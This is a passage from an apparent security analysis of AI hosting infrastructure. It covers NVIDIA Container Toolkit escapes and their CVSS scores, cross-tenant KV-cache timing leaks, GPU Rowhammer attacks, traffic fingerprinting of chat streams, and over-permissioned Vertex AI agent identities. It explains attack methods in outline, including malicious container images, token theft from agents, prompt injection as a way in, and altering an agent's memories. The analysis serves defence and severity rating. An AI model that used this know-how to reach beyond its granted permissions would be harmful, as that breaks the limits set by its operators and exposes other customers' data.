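NVIDIA's bulletin, reprinted in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), lists every toolkit version up to 1.17.7 as vulnerable and 1.17.8 as the fix. In the newer Container Device Interface mode, only versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable. For the GPU Operator, NVIDIA lists versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable and 25.3.1 as the fix, but Wiz lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable too. Wiz's list is probably wrong, because NVIDIA makes the product and Wiz's own workaround instructions address versions before 25.3.1. The workaround is to switch off the faulty step.

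Wiz estimated that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. It indicates how widespread the toolkit is, but it probably counts a company with one neglected test machine the same as a GPU cloud with thousands of servers. It also does not show how many of those environments run containers from strangers, which matters far more.

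### The vector behind the 9.0

NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0 under CVSS 3.1. The CVE record in the GCVE database (2025) lists the metric values behind that score. NVIDIA did not publish its reasons for choosing them, but the likely reasons are easy to infer.

| Metric | NVIDIA's choice | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Adjacent | The attacker must already have a way into the environment that runs the containers |
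| Attack Complexity | Low | The attack works the same way every time |
| Privileges Required | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary user's right to run a container |
| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | The attack starts in the container and harms the host |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | High for all three | Full control of the host lets the attacker read, change or stop anything on it |

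These choices give an Exploitability of 2.27 and an Impact of 6.05. Their sum, multiplied by 1.08, is 8.98, which rounds up to 9.0, the lowest score that counts as critical.

Attack Vector is the debatable choice. The contest's organiser also published an advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), which changes Adjacent to Local and leaves everything else alone. The score falls to 8.8, so the flaw is no longer critical. (The same advisory dates the report to NVIDIA to 5 June, against Wiz's 17 May. Perhaps one is the formal submission and the other the demonstration.)

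The attack vector could also be scored as Network. In the same bulletin, NVIDIA chose Network for a second toolkit flaw, CVE-2025-23267, which an attacker also exploits through a specially made container image. With Network, NVIDIAScape would score 9.9. On a GPU cloud where anyone can open an account, a scorer could also argue that the attacker needs no privileges, which would raise the score to 10.0.

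Red Hat, the maker of a widely used Linux system, keeps the 9.0 score and the vector in *CVE-2025-23266* but rates the flaw Important, one level below Critical, because the attacker must already have local access and low privileges within a containerised environment. That rating is sensible for most of Red Hat's customers, who run their own containers. It is much less reassuring for a company that sells GPU time to the public, because every customer has that access and those privileges on signing up.

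The US National Vulnerability Database has not added a score of its own, as NVD's *CVE-2025-23266 Detail* (2025) shows.

### What changes on a single-tenant machine

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example runs its model on a virtual machine rented from a large cloud provider, and all the containers on that machine belong to the insurer. An attacker who escaped from a container would reach a "host" that is the insurer's own virtual machine. The provider's separation between virtual machines would still protect other tenants.

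The attacker would also have to get a malicious image onto that machine, for example by persuading a developer to download one or by tampering with the insurer's image store. The attacker's code would then already be running in one of the insurer's containers. If that is the only container on the machine, the escape may give the attacker little more access, because the container already handles the claims data and may be able to use the machine's service identity. The insurer could reasonably set the scope to unchanged in its environmental score, which gives 8.0.

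An escape exposes more if the insurer runs a Kubernetes cluster in which a harmless-looking experiment shares machines with the claims assistant. When Wiz reported an earlier flaw in the toolkit, it pointed out that an attacker who escapes in a shared environment can reach the secrets of other applications on the same machine or even across the cluster. The severity score reflects this difference poorly. It rises only from 8.0 on a dedicated machine to 10.0 on a public GPU cloud, while the blast radius grows from one company's application to the private data of every customer on the server.

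### Why internet exposure is a poor guide here

For NVIDIAScape, Wiz states that "internet exposure is not a relevant factor for triaging this vulnerability", although many organisations fix internet-facing machines first. The attack comes in with the container image, so it can reach even a GPU server deep inside a private network. Wiz recommends starting with the hosts that are likely to run images from untrusted or public sources, and checking which of them use the toolkit.

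This creates a problem for rules such as CISA's 2026 directive, which makes internet exposure one of its four factors. When CISA assessed NVIDIAScape in July 2025, it recorded no exploitation, rated the attack as not automatable, and rated the technical impact as total. For a GPU server on an internal network, technical impact is therefore the only one of the four factors that signals danger. This hardly matters to a government office that runs its own containers. But the matching FedRAMP rules also apply to cloud providers, and a provider that runs customers' containers would be wrong to treat this flaw as routine.

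CISA's entry was also out of date when the agency made it. It is dated 18 July 2025, a day after Wiz published its working example, but still lists the exploitation status as "none". Changing the status to "proof of concept" would move a server of high importance from Track* to Attend in CISA's decision tree. In June 2026, EPSS estimated a 0.17% chance of exploitation within 30 days, lower than its estimate for about six in ten CVEs. That estimate offers little reassurance, because a decoy machine on the internet would not detect a customer uploading a malicious image to a private GPU cloud.

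Network exposure matters a great deal for CVE-2026-47483, a flaw in another NVIDIA tool, which reports the temperature and workload of GPUs. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that anyone who can reach the service over the network can crash it, and that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 such servers open to the internet, none of which required a login. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.2. A rule that puts exposed machines first would rank this crash above NVIDIAScape, which lets an attacker take over the whole host. The priority of NVIDIAScape should depend on who can choose the images that run on a machine, which on a public GPU cloud is anyone who signs up for an account.

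### The 2024 flaw and the tests on AI hosting providers

Wiz had already found another escape through the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which also scored 9.0, and reported it to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. The toolkit checked the customer's file paths once and then attached the files one after another. Attaching the first file could change the folder from which the toolkit took the second, so a path that had passed the check could end up pointing outside the container. The host's entire file system then appeared inside the container. It was read-only, but the attacker could still send commands to the host's container software to start a new container with full privileges.

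NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 on 26 September 2024. The fix was incomplete, as Trend Micro also found when it examined the patch that October. NVIDIA needed a second CVE, CVE-2025-23359, and another release, 1.17.4. Wiz withheld the technical details until then.

In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe how they used the 2024 flaw at two providers that run customers' models. The companies' security teams were involved in the repair.

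- At Replicate, they escaped onto the host and found the password to a central queue that passed users' prompts to the models and the models' predictions back. An attacker with that password could have read other customers' prompts and predictions, for private models as well as public ones, and interfered with them.
- At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host held powerful credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines. With them, the researchers could get at customers' secrets, source code and models.

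Their slides sum up the flaw as "If you control the container image – you win". According to the talk's abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), Wiz tested the flaw on all major AI platforms and found every one susceptible. The abstract does not name the platforms. Nor does susceptibility necessarily mean that customer data was accessible, since the abstract says the escape gave access to other tenants' data only in some cases.

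In an earlier test at Hugging Face, Wiz needed no flaw in the toolkit. It uploaded a malicious model in the Pickle format and had the platform run it. Hugging Face scans Pickle files and marks dangerous ones, but at the time it ran them anyway because so many users depended on the format. From inside the container, the researchers queried the metadata service, obtained the underlying machine's identity and used it to read secrets in the shared cluster. In a second Hugging Face service, they found an internal store of container images where they could overwrite images, including those of other customers. These weaknesses were unsafe settings in a hosted service, so a rule based on CVE scores would have missed them. Wiz recommended blocking containers' access to the metadata service and requiring a login for internal image stores.

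Wiz also examined SAP's AI Core, and reports that providers like SAP tend to run customers' models and training jobs as containers in shared environments. Its evidence comes from researchers who looked for a way in and told the companies what they found. This shows what an attacker could have done, but is little indication of how often criminals have tried.

### What researchers have found in the toolkit since

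Researchers have continued to find escapes through the toolkit. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, a researcher from IBM's X-Force team exploited it with a single bug and won $50,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Another team ran out of time, but a day later two more researchers succeeded with a different kind of bug, an error in the handling of freed memory (Childs, 2026). The public bug-reporting site huntr lists several more escape reports from March to May 2026 (*nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*). Some are still pending, and others are duplicates, which suggests that several people were finding the same bugs.

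On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, which affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-24260*, 2026). Version 1.19.1 contains the fix, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. Like the 2024 flaw, this one comes from a gap between checking something and using it.

NVIDIA scored it 8.5, while AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives 8.3, and the vectors behind the two scores describe different attacks. NVIDIA's vector describes an attacker who has an account and doesn't need anyone else to act, which fits a customer of a shared GPU cloud. The attacker in AWS's vector has no account and needs another person to do something, which fits a user who runs a malicious image on their own machine. Each vector is reasonable for one kind of tenancy, but an organisation that copies only the score cannot tell which kind it describes.

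### Are containers enough isolation?

Wiz concludes that a container should never be the only barrier between tenants, and that a provider should add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. The evidence above supports the first point well. The weakness is also not limited to NVIDIA's software, since Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three more escape flaws in runC, the program that Docker uses to create containers.

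Vulnerabilities are also being found in the kernel, the operating system core that containers share. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026 and warns that major Linux distributions are slow to pass on the fixes. The count overstates the problem because the kernel's maintainers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of these bugs will not let an attacker escape a container. The companies raising the alarm also sell AI tools that find such bugs. Still, an attacker needs only one bug that allows an escape, and AI now finds kernel bugs quickly.

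Virtual machines have security flaws too. On the same day that Wiz exploited the toolkit in Berlin, the security company STAR Labs escaped from a virtual machine. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* reports that one of its researchers exploited the virtualisation software VMware a year later. Docker Sandboxes, a product that isolates AI agents from the host, had two flaws in September 2026 that let a malicious guest reach past its shared workspace, with CVSS 4.0 scores of 9.4 and 8.7 (Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026)). gVisor, Google's hardened sandbox for containers, did not stop the 2024 toolkit flaw, although Wiz found that the last stage of its attack needed changes to work there on some systems.

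These failures weaken the case for relying on any single barrier, but the barriers are still not equally strong, because a container shares a whole kernel with its neighbours, whereas a virtual machine shares a much smaller set of functions with its host. Docker's weak points were in the parts that the guest and host shared, such as the workspace, just as the toolkit was the weak point between container and host. If a provider uses both barriers, an attacker must find a flaw in each.

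Wiz does not discuss the drawbacks of the second barrier. The loss of speed is small, since a provider can give a virtual machine direct control of a GPU, and the model's arithmetic then runs at close to full speed. The larger drawback is idle hardware. If ten customers each need a GPU for six minutes an hour, containers could in principle serve them all from one GPU. Giving each customer a virtual machine with its own GPU would take ten GPUs, each idle nine-tenths of the time. Providers can reduce the waste by starting and stopping machines on demand, but then customers wait while an operating system starts. They can also split a GPU into hardware partitions, but this limits how much memory and computing power each customer gets.

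Whether the stronger isolation of a virtual machine is worth the extra cost depends on who shares the server. It is worthwhile for customers who have no reason to trust one another, because the container software separating them has failed repeatedly and one failure exposes them all. For one company's own applications, containers and prompt patching are often enough, provided the most sensitive application does not share a machine with container images from strangers. The insurer rents a virtual machine, so it already has the stronger barrier between itself and other tenants, and it keeps the convenience of containers inside it.

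Even with virtual machines, each customer of a hosting provider needs credentials that open only its own data. At Replicate and DigitalOcean, the escape became dangerous because the host held a password to a shared queue or credentials for a whole cluster. If a provider puts the same credentials inside each customer's virtual machine, an attacker who takes over that machine gets them without having to escape it. Virtual machines also don't by themselves prevent leaks through GPU memory that customers share.

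## Leaks between customers through shared caches and GPU memory

Tenants who share a model server or a GPU also share its memory, so one tenant can sometimes learn or damage another's data without a container escape. Some attacks use a side channel, a measurable by-product of a computation, such as its duration, that depends on data the observer should not see. Others corrupt the stored data. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds on commercial services and hardware. These attacks are harder to rate than NVIDIAScape because they need particular conditions and the flaws may have no CVE.

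### Why a fast reply can reveal another customer's prompt

For each token in a prompt, a language model computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, and uses them to process later tokens. In today's chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can therefore compute the keys and values for that opening once, store them in the KV cache, and reuse them for the second prompt. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) cites speed-ups of 1.5 to 10 times on GPUs and notes that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached tokens on its GPT-5 models. Chat applications benefit a lot because every request starts with the same instructions.

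Reuse also makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker has to guess that opening exactly, since a different first word prevents any match. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described such timing channels in serving software and online services, and its researchers notified the developers in September 2024.

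### Tests on live services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a separate account, playing the attacker, then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. The researchers timed 250 replies to the attacker's prompts and 250 replies to fresh random prompts, which could not be in the cache. They counted a difference in timing as evidence of caching only if the chance of it arising without caching was less than one in 100 million.

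Eight of the 17 companies cached prompts. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. At OpenAI and Azure, this was an embedding model, which turns documents into numbers for a retrieval store. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models shared caches only within one organisation, as their documentation stated.

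Gu and colleagues scored how well a single timing separated cached from uncached prompts, on a scale where guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.0. Most services scored around 0.8. Replicate scored 1.0, based on the processing time its server reported, which excludes network delay. An attacker willing to miss many matches could be almost certain of the ones they found. For short prompts, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. On most of the affected services, the victim had to send the prompt only once, but the embedding models needed 25 requests, perhaps because requests were spread across several servers with separate caches.

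Reading another customer's prompt word by word is much harder than confirming a guess. Gu and colleagues tried to extend a known opening one token at a time and failed, because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, and one mistake ruins every later step. They also could not repeat a measurement, because the attacker's own probe puts the guessed text in the cache. An earlier simulation extracted prompts, but it ran without network delay, cleared the cache between attempts and needed over 200 measurements per token on average. The realistic target is a prompt built from a known template with one private field, such as a customer's name. Even then, the attacker must distinguish prompts that differ by a few tokens.

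After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five companies made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. A year later, Fahey showed that a gateway could undo this protection. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many providers, sends its customers' requests under its own account by default, so they appear to a provider to come from a single organisation. Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between 12 November and 8 December 2025, sending about 9,000 requests with 4,096-token prompts.

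| Provider | Separate accounts, contacted directly | Separate OpenRouter accounts, default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Every reply that gave a count of cached tokens showed a match |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in timing |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of requests reported a match |

Groq's result required no timing, because the reply listed how many tokens came from the cache, which customers use to check their bills. OpenAI's low rate may be partly due to its routing between servers, since Fahey's simulated victim sent each prompt only once. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter. Fahey tested only one model per provider. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply to the invitation. Its current behaviour may differ.

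A company's own gateway can create the same problem if it serves several tenants with one key. The insurer's claims assistant is a less promising target because the application puts its own instructions, and perhaps the customer's record, before the customer's text. An attacker therefore cannot choose the start of the prompt, which is necessary for guessing someone else's prompt.

### What separate caches cost

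The most direct defence is a separate cache for each tenant. Gu and colleagues expected this to cause little performance loss, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found a larger loss. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, 7% of the cached material was reusable within one user's requests and 25% across users. Separate caches per user increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

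A business customer would probably see shorter delays than these, because the experiment separated individual users. A provider that separates only companies can still reuse the insurer's instructions for all of the insurer's claimants. The vLLM model server has supported this since version 0.9 through a request field called cache_salt, which *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists among its references. Requests share cached material only if they carry the same value, so whoever runs the gateway has to set a different one for each tenant.

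Some proposed defences isolate only part of the cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* proposes SafeKV, which sorts cached text by how private it is and shares the harmless part. This keeps most of the speed but depends on the software recognising what is private. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a system that watches how users reuse one another's cached text and isolates prompt openings whose sharing looks suspicious. *CachePrune* (2026) also aims to keep the speed of sharing without the leak. Another defence delays fast replies until they look like slow ones, so the provider still saves computing time but the customer loses the speed. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) describes a weakness in this defence. When the server skips work for one request, every other request in the queue moves forward sooner, so an attacker can measure those instead.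 The attack works only if no other tenant's request arrives in the short window around the probe, and on a busy server one often will.

### How repeated reading flips bits in GPU memory

GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Memory makers added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it with decoy rows.

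In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause such flips on a separate graphics card. They spent about 30 hours on each of four banks (sections of memory) of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and found eight flips in total. They found none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses a different kind of memory, HBM.

Very few bit flips were enough to ruin a model. The researchers placed image-recognition models' weights in a vulnerable spot in memory and tried four different flips on five models. Two of the flips cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, and the other two had almost no effect. The harmful flips changed the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number, and flipping that bit multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. The attack required that the attacker and victim take turns on the same GPU, that error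 correction be off, and that the victim's software immediately reuse memory that others had freed.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked a more useful target, the page tables, which record what memory each program may use. They found 34 bit flips in six banks of an A6000, nine of them usable. The search took about three hours per usable flip. After that, an ordinary program could read and write all of the GPU's memory in under 20 seconds. With this access, they recovered another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also reduced the accuracy of five image models to 0.1% by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library.

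The team then used bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take full control of the host. The attack worked even with the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts a device's access to the host's memory, switched on. A machine with one tenant is therefore also at risk, because any program that can use the GPU, including one started by an intruder, could gain administrator access to the machine.

Two other groups also reached the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off. *GeForge*, by Wan, also demonstrated its attack on a cheaper card, the RTX 3060. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, provides the best evidence of how common the weakness is. Their attack caused bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of eight cards from the next generation, Ada. The 16 A6000s had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so a result from a single card is a poor guide to the rest.

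All of these attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. On these cards, ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence, and it was enough when attacks caused so few flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then hammered the target rows much harder than the decoys and got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000.

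| Attack | Cards that flipped | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | GPU memory; host memory with IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | GPU memory; control of the host with IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 | 758 | GPU memory; host memory with IOMMU off |
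| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

GPUThor's headline figure of 23,500 times more bit flips than GPUHammer compares an A5000 with GPUHammer's A6000. Between A6000s, the ratio is about 7,200. These were different physical cards, but a seventeenfold variation between cards is too small to explain that ratio.

With so many flips, some blocks contain two or three at once. ECC can miscorrect three flips and let corrupted data through. Two flips trigger an alarm that shuts the GPU down, but only after about ten milliseconds, and the researchers found that the attacker's program could use the corrupted data in that time. Failed attempts crashed the A6000 about once an hour with ECC on, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that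 the attack gains control with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000, because the other three were rented and the provider did not let the team turn ECC on.

### Protecting GPU memory

ECC is still worth enabling because it stops the weaker attacks. GPUHammer found that on an A6000 it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%, cut memory bandwidth by up to 12% and used about 6.5% of the memory. GPUBreach found two providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, evidently because they consider this overhead too high.

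A tenant with a dedicated GPU shares it with no one, but the GPU sits idle whenever that tenant isn't using it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one card into partitions with separate memory channels. The GPUHammer team expected this separation to block attacks on another tenant's data, while the GPUBreach team lists the effect of its attack on partitioned GPUs as unknown. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for US researchers, advised its members in April to avoid sharing GPUs between tenants. In August, after GPUThor, OSG told them to prioritize shared systems with GDDR6 memory and warned that a driver update alone would not fully fix a hardware problem.

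Most large models run on data-centre cards with HBM, and the GPUBreach paper says that nobody had yet shown Rowhammer on those. The danger is therefore greatest for smaller models on cheaper cards, where a provider has most reason to put several customers on the same card. HBM may prove vulnerable too. GDDR6 also looked resistant until researchers learned how to attack it, and the number of bit flips on one type of card rose from 16 to 114,000 per gigabyte in about a year.

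### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a conversation without an account or a place on the victim's GPU. Encryption hides the words, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. If every packet holds one token, anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or a hotel Wi-Fi operator, can work out the length of each token. Weiss and colleagues used these lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

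*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that large providers responded by sending several tokens together and padding packets with filler. These measures obscure the size of a token but leave other clues. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which covered 28 models, trained a classifier on packet sizes and timing together. The study sent a model 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, and added 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. It kept 20 of the wordings out of training to check that the classifier had learned the topic and not the phrasing.

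How useful such a classifier is depends on how many false alarms it raises. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, an eavesdropper gets about 100 false alarms for each real case. A flag is therefore poor evidence against any one person, though it may be enough for a government choosing whom to watch more closely.

Traffic analysis can also identify which model produced a reply. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), packet sizes gave 87.8% accuracy on this task and timing gave 66.5%. Padding weakens the packet-size signal, but hiding the timing means holding text back, which makes a chat feel slower. *NetEcho* (2025) examined seven common set-ups, including defences, and measured how much their packet traces still revealed by trying to recover conversation topics.

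### Rating a leak that depends on luck and neighbours

The CVSS base score has no metric for the chance that an attacker shares hardware with a worthwhile victim, and it doesn't easily account for a leak that confirms guesses instead of exposing files. The cache sharing that Fahey found at Fireworks through OpenRouter is a good test case. Nobody has published an official score for it, so this CVSS 3.1 vector is illustrative: AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N.

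The attacker works over the network with an ordinary account, and the victim does nothing unusual. Attack complexity is High because the attacker must guess the long opening of a prompt while it is still cached and detect a small timing difference in noisy measurements. Confidentiality impact is Low because the attacker learns only whether the guess was right.

- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.620
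- Base score = RoundUp(3.032) = 3.1, which is low

Reasonable scorers could disagree with three of these choices, and the score climbs with each one they change.

| Changed judgement, added to those above it | Argument for it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.1 |
| Complexity Low | At Groq the reply lists the cached tokens, so there is no noise | 4.3 |
| Confidentiality High | One confirmed guess could reveal a named person's insurance claim | 6.5 |
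| Scope Changed | The leak crosses the boundary between customers | 7.7 |

The first change is right for Groq but wrong for Fireworks, so one gateway flaw would get two scores. The second depends on what customers put in their prompts, which a gateway's operator may not know. The third is the weakest, since one could equally say that the cache and its contents belong to a single system. Integrity could be contested too. *HijackKV* (2026) examines how attackers can use cached material to hijack a model's output, although in a more permissive kind of cache that reuses text from any position in a prompt.

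Noise also makes scoring difficult. Under CVSS 4.0, the number of attempts an attack needs does not affect its complexity rating. This is reasonable for Rowhammer, where an attacker can keep trying, but not for cache timing, where the first probe makes the second unreliable.

GPUBreach scores much higher on the same scale, at 7.8 with local access, high complexity, low privileges, changed scope and total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the scorer decides that hours of searching for a usable bit flip do not count as high complexity, the score rises to 8.8, the same as the Zero Day Initiative's score for NVIDIAScape. An eavesdropper who infers topics needs no account, and with the other choices from the cache example, that attack scores 3.7. CVSS separates a total takeover from a partial leak well enough, but it is much worse at separating leaks that matter from leaks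 that don't. Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws at least has a category for extracting other users' inputs.

A vulnerability may also have no official severity score. NVIDIA responded to GPUThor with a security notice, which The Next Web dates to 21 August 2026. A notice is a reasonable response to a physical weakness in memory chips, but a company that finds flaws only by scanning for CVEs could miss it.

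SSVC works without a CVE, because the owner can answer its questions directly. For an important server with a shared A6000, CISA's tree gives Attend, because public attack code exists, the attack is hard to automate from start to finish, and the attacker gains total control. Cache sharing through a gateway gives the attacker only partial control and gets Track*. For the insurer, which rents a whole virtual machine, the decision for the GPU attack depends on whether another customer's machine uses the same card and whether ECC is on. The provider can answer both questions, and the insurer should ask before signing the contract.

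## Vertex AI: agents that inherit too many permissions

An attacker can sometimes get a company's files by running code inside an AI agent and using the permissions of the agent's service identity, without breaking out of a container or reading another tenant's memory. In early 2026 two security companies tested this on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems. They found that the identity Google gave agents by default could read every stored file in the customer's project. Google initially responded that the service was working as intended.

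### How an agent gets its identity

Google Cloud customers group their resources into projects and keep files in containers called buckets. Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents, runs the customer's code on machines that Google manages. (Google has since renamed the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Agent Engine is now Agent Runtime.) An agent has to prove its identity before it can use other cloud services, so Google attaches a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. Google also gives this account its role in the project automatically (Google Cloud, *Service agents*), and the customer may never have looked at its permissions. A speaker at a security conference in August 2026 counted 200 service agents across 153 Google services (*BSides Las Vegas 2026* (2026)).

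When the agent needs to read a file, its code gets a temporary credential, called an access token, from the metadata service and sends it with the request to the storage service, which checks whether the identity behind the token has permission. Neither service can distinguish between parts of the agent's code, so a malicious line hidden in a developer's currency converter gets the same token as the rest of the converter. Anyone who can choose the code that an agent runs therefore gets the agent's permissions.

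An attacker might supply that code by altering an existing agent or persuading a developer to install a ready-made one. Prompt injection could also work if the agent has a tool that runs code or fetches any address it receives. The Vertex AI researchers uploaded their code themselves, so their results show what an attacker can reach from inside an agent, but not how easily an outsider could get in.

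### XM Cyber: from a minor role to the project's data

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, a report for the security company XM Cyber, worked out how little access an attacker would need. In both of their findings, the attacker is someone who already has a limited account in the customer's project, such as a contractor or an intruder with a stolen login.

On Agent Engine, the attacker needs permission to update an existing agent. Developers write an agent's tools in Python, and the platform runs whatever Python they upload. The researchers hid remote-control code in a currency conversion tool, which let them take the service agent's token when somebody used the tool. Developers normally upload an agent through a storage bucket, but the researchers found that a public bucket belonging to any account works, so the attacker does not also need storage permissions.

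The token let them list and read all the project's buckets, and read every chat session and the memories that agents keep between sessions. Shparaga and Hasson emphasise the reading, but they list every permission over memories, including changing and deleting them. An attacker could presumably plant a false memory for the agent to act on later, though the researchers do not report trying this.

How much the attacker gains depends on the role they start with. According to the role lists in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, as of July 2026, a Viewer of the platform can already read sessions and memories, and an Editor can change them. The stolen token therefore gives an Editor little beyond access to the storage buckets, while someone who holds only the update permission gains access to the sessions, memories and buckets.

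The other finding concerns Ray, an open-source library for spreading AI work over many machines. When a customer set up a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, Google attached a different service agent to the cluster's main machine. The Viewer role is supposed to be read-only, but the web console gave users with that role a link to a command line on that machine with full administrator rights. From there they could take the service agent's token and use it to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

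The service agent's role also included permission to obtain tokens for other accounts. Using it would have been much worse, but the attempt failed because Google had limited the token's scopes, the list of services the token works with. As of July 2026, the Viewer role still contained the two permissions the attack needs, although that alone does not prove the link still works.

### Unit 42: inside the customer's project and Google's own

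Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed its own malicious agent and examined what it could reach. The Hacker News (2026) published the findings in March 2026. The test did not examine how an attacker gets in, but a developer who installs a stranger's ready-made agent would put that agent in the same position.

According to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, the default service agent's token gave unrestricted read access to all the storage buckets in the customer's project, which agrees with XM Cyber's result. Unit 42 then turned to the parts of the system that belong to Google, and the same token worked there too:

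- **Private software repositories.** The researchers downloaded the container images that form the core of Agent Engine. Ordinary customer accounts could not open these repositories. The token also let them list restricted images that they had not known about.
- **The project that hosts the agent.** Google creates a separate project of its own for each deployed agent. The researchers found the agent's build files there, and one of them named a restricted internal bucket. They tried to open that bucket and could not.

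The build files included the agent's code in the unsafe Pickle format. Unit 42 did not test whether an attacker could alter the file.

Reading Google's images exposes its source code, which might help someone find more flaws. Changing them would be far more serious, because an attacker could then plant code in software that other customers run. Google told Unit 42 that it has controls that nobody can override to stop the service agent from altering production images. Without such controls, every customer of the service would have been at risk.

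Unit 42 also objected to the token's scopes, which covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Access requires both the scope and a matching permission. Google does not grant the permission by default, so the researchers could not read anyone's email with the token. But customers could not edit the scopes, so if an administrator later granted the permission by mistake, the scopes would not block access.

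### Is an unsafe default a vulnerability?

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents. It also recommended "Bring Your Own Service Account", in which customers replace the default service agent with an account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's sample code may no longer run. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents*, Google addressed the issue through the new documentation.

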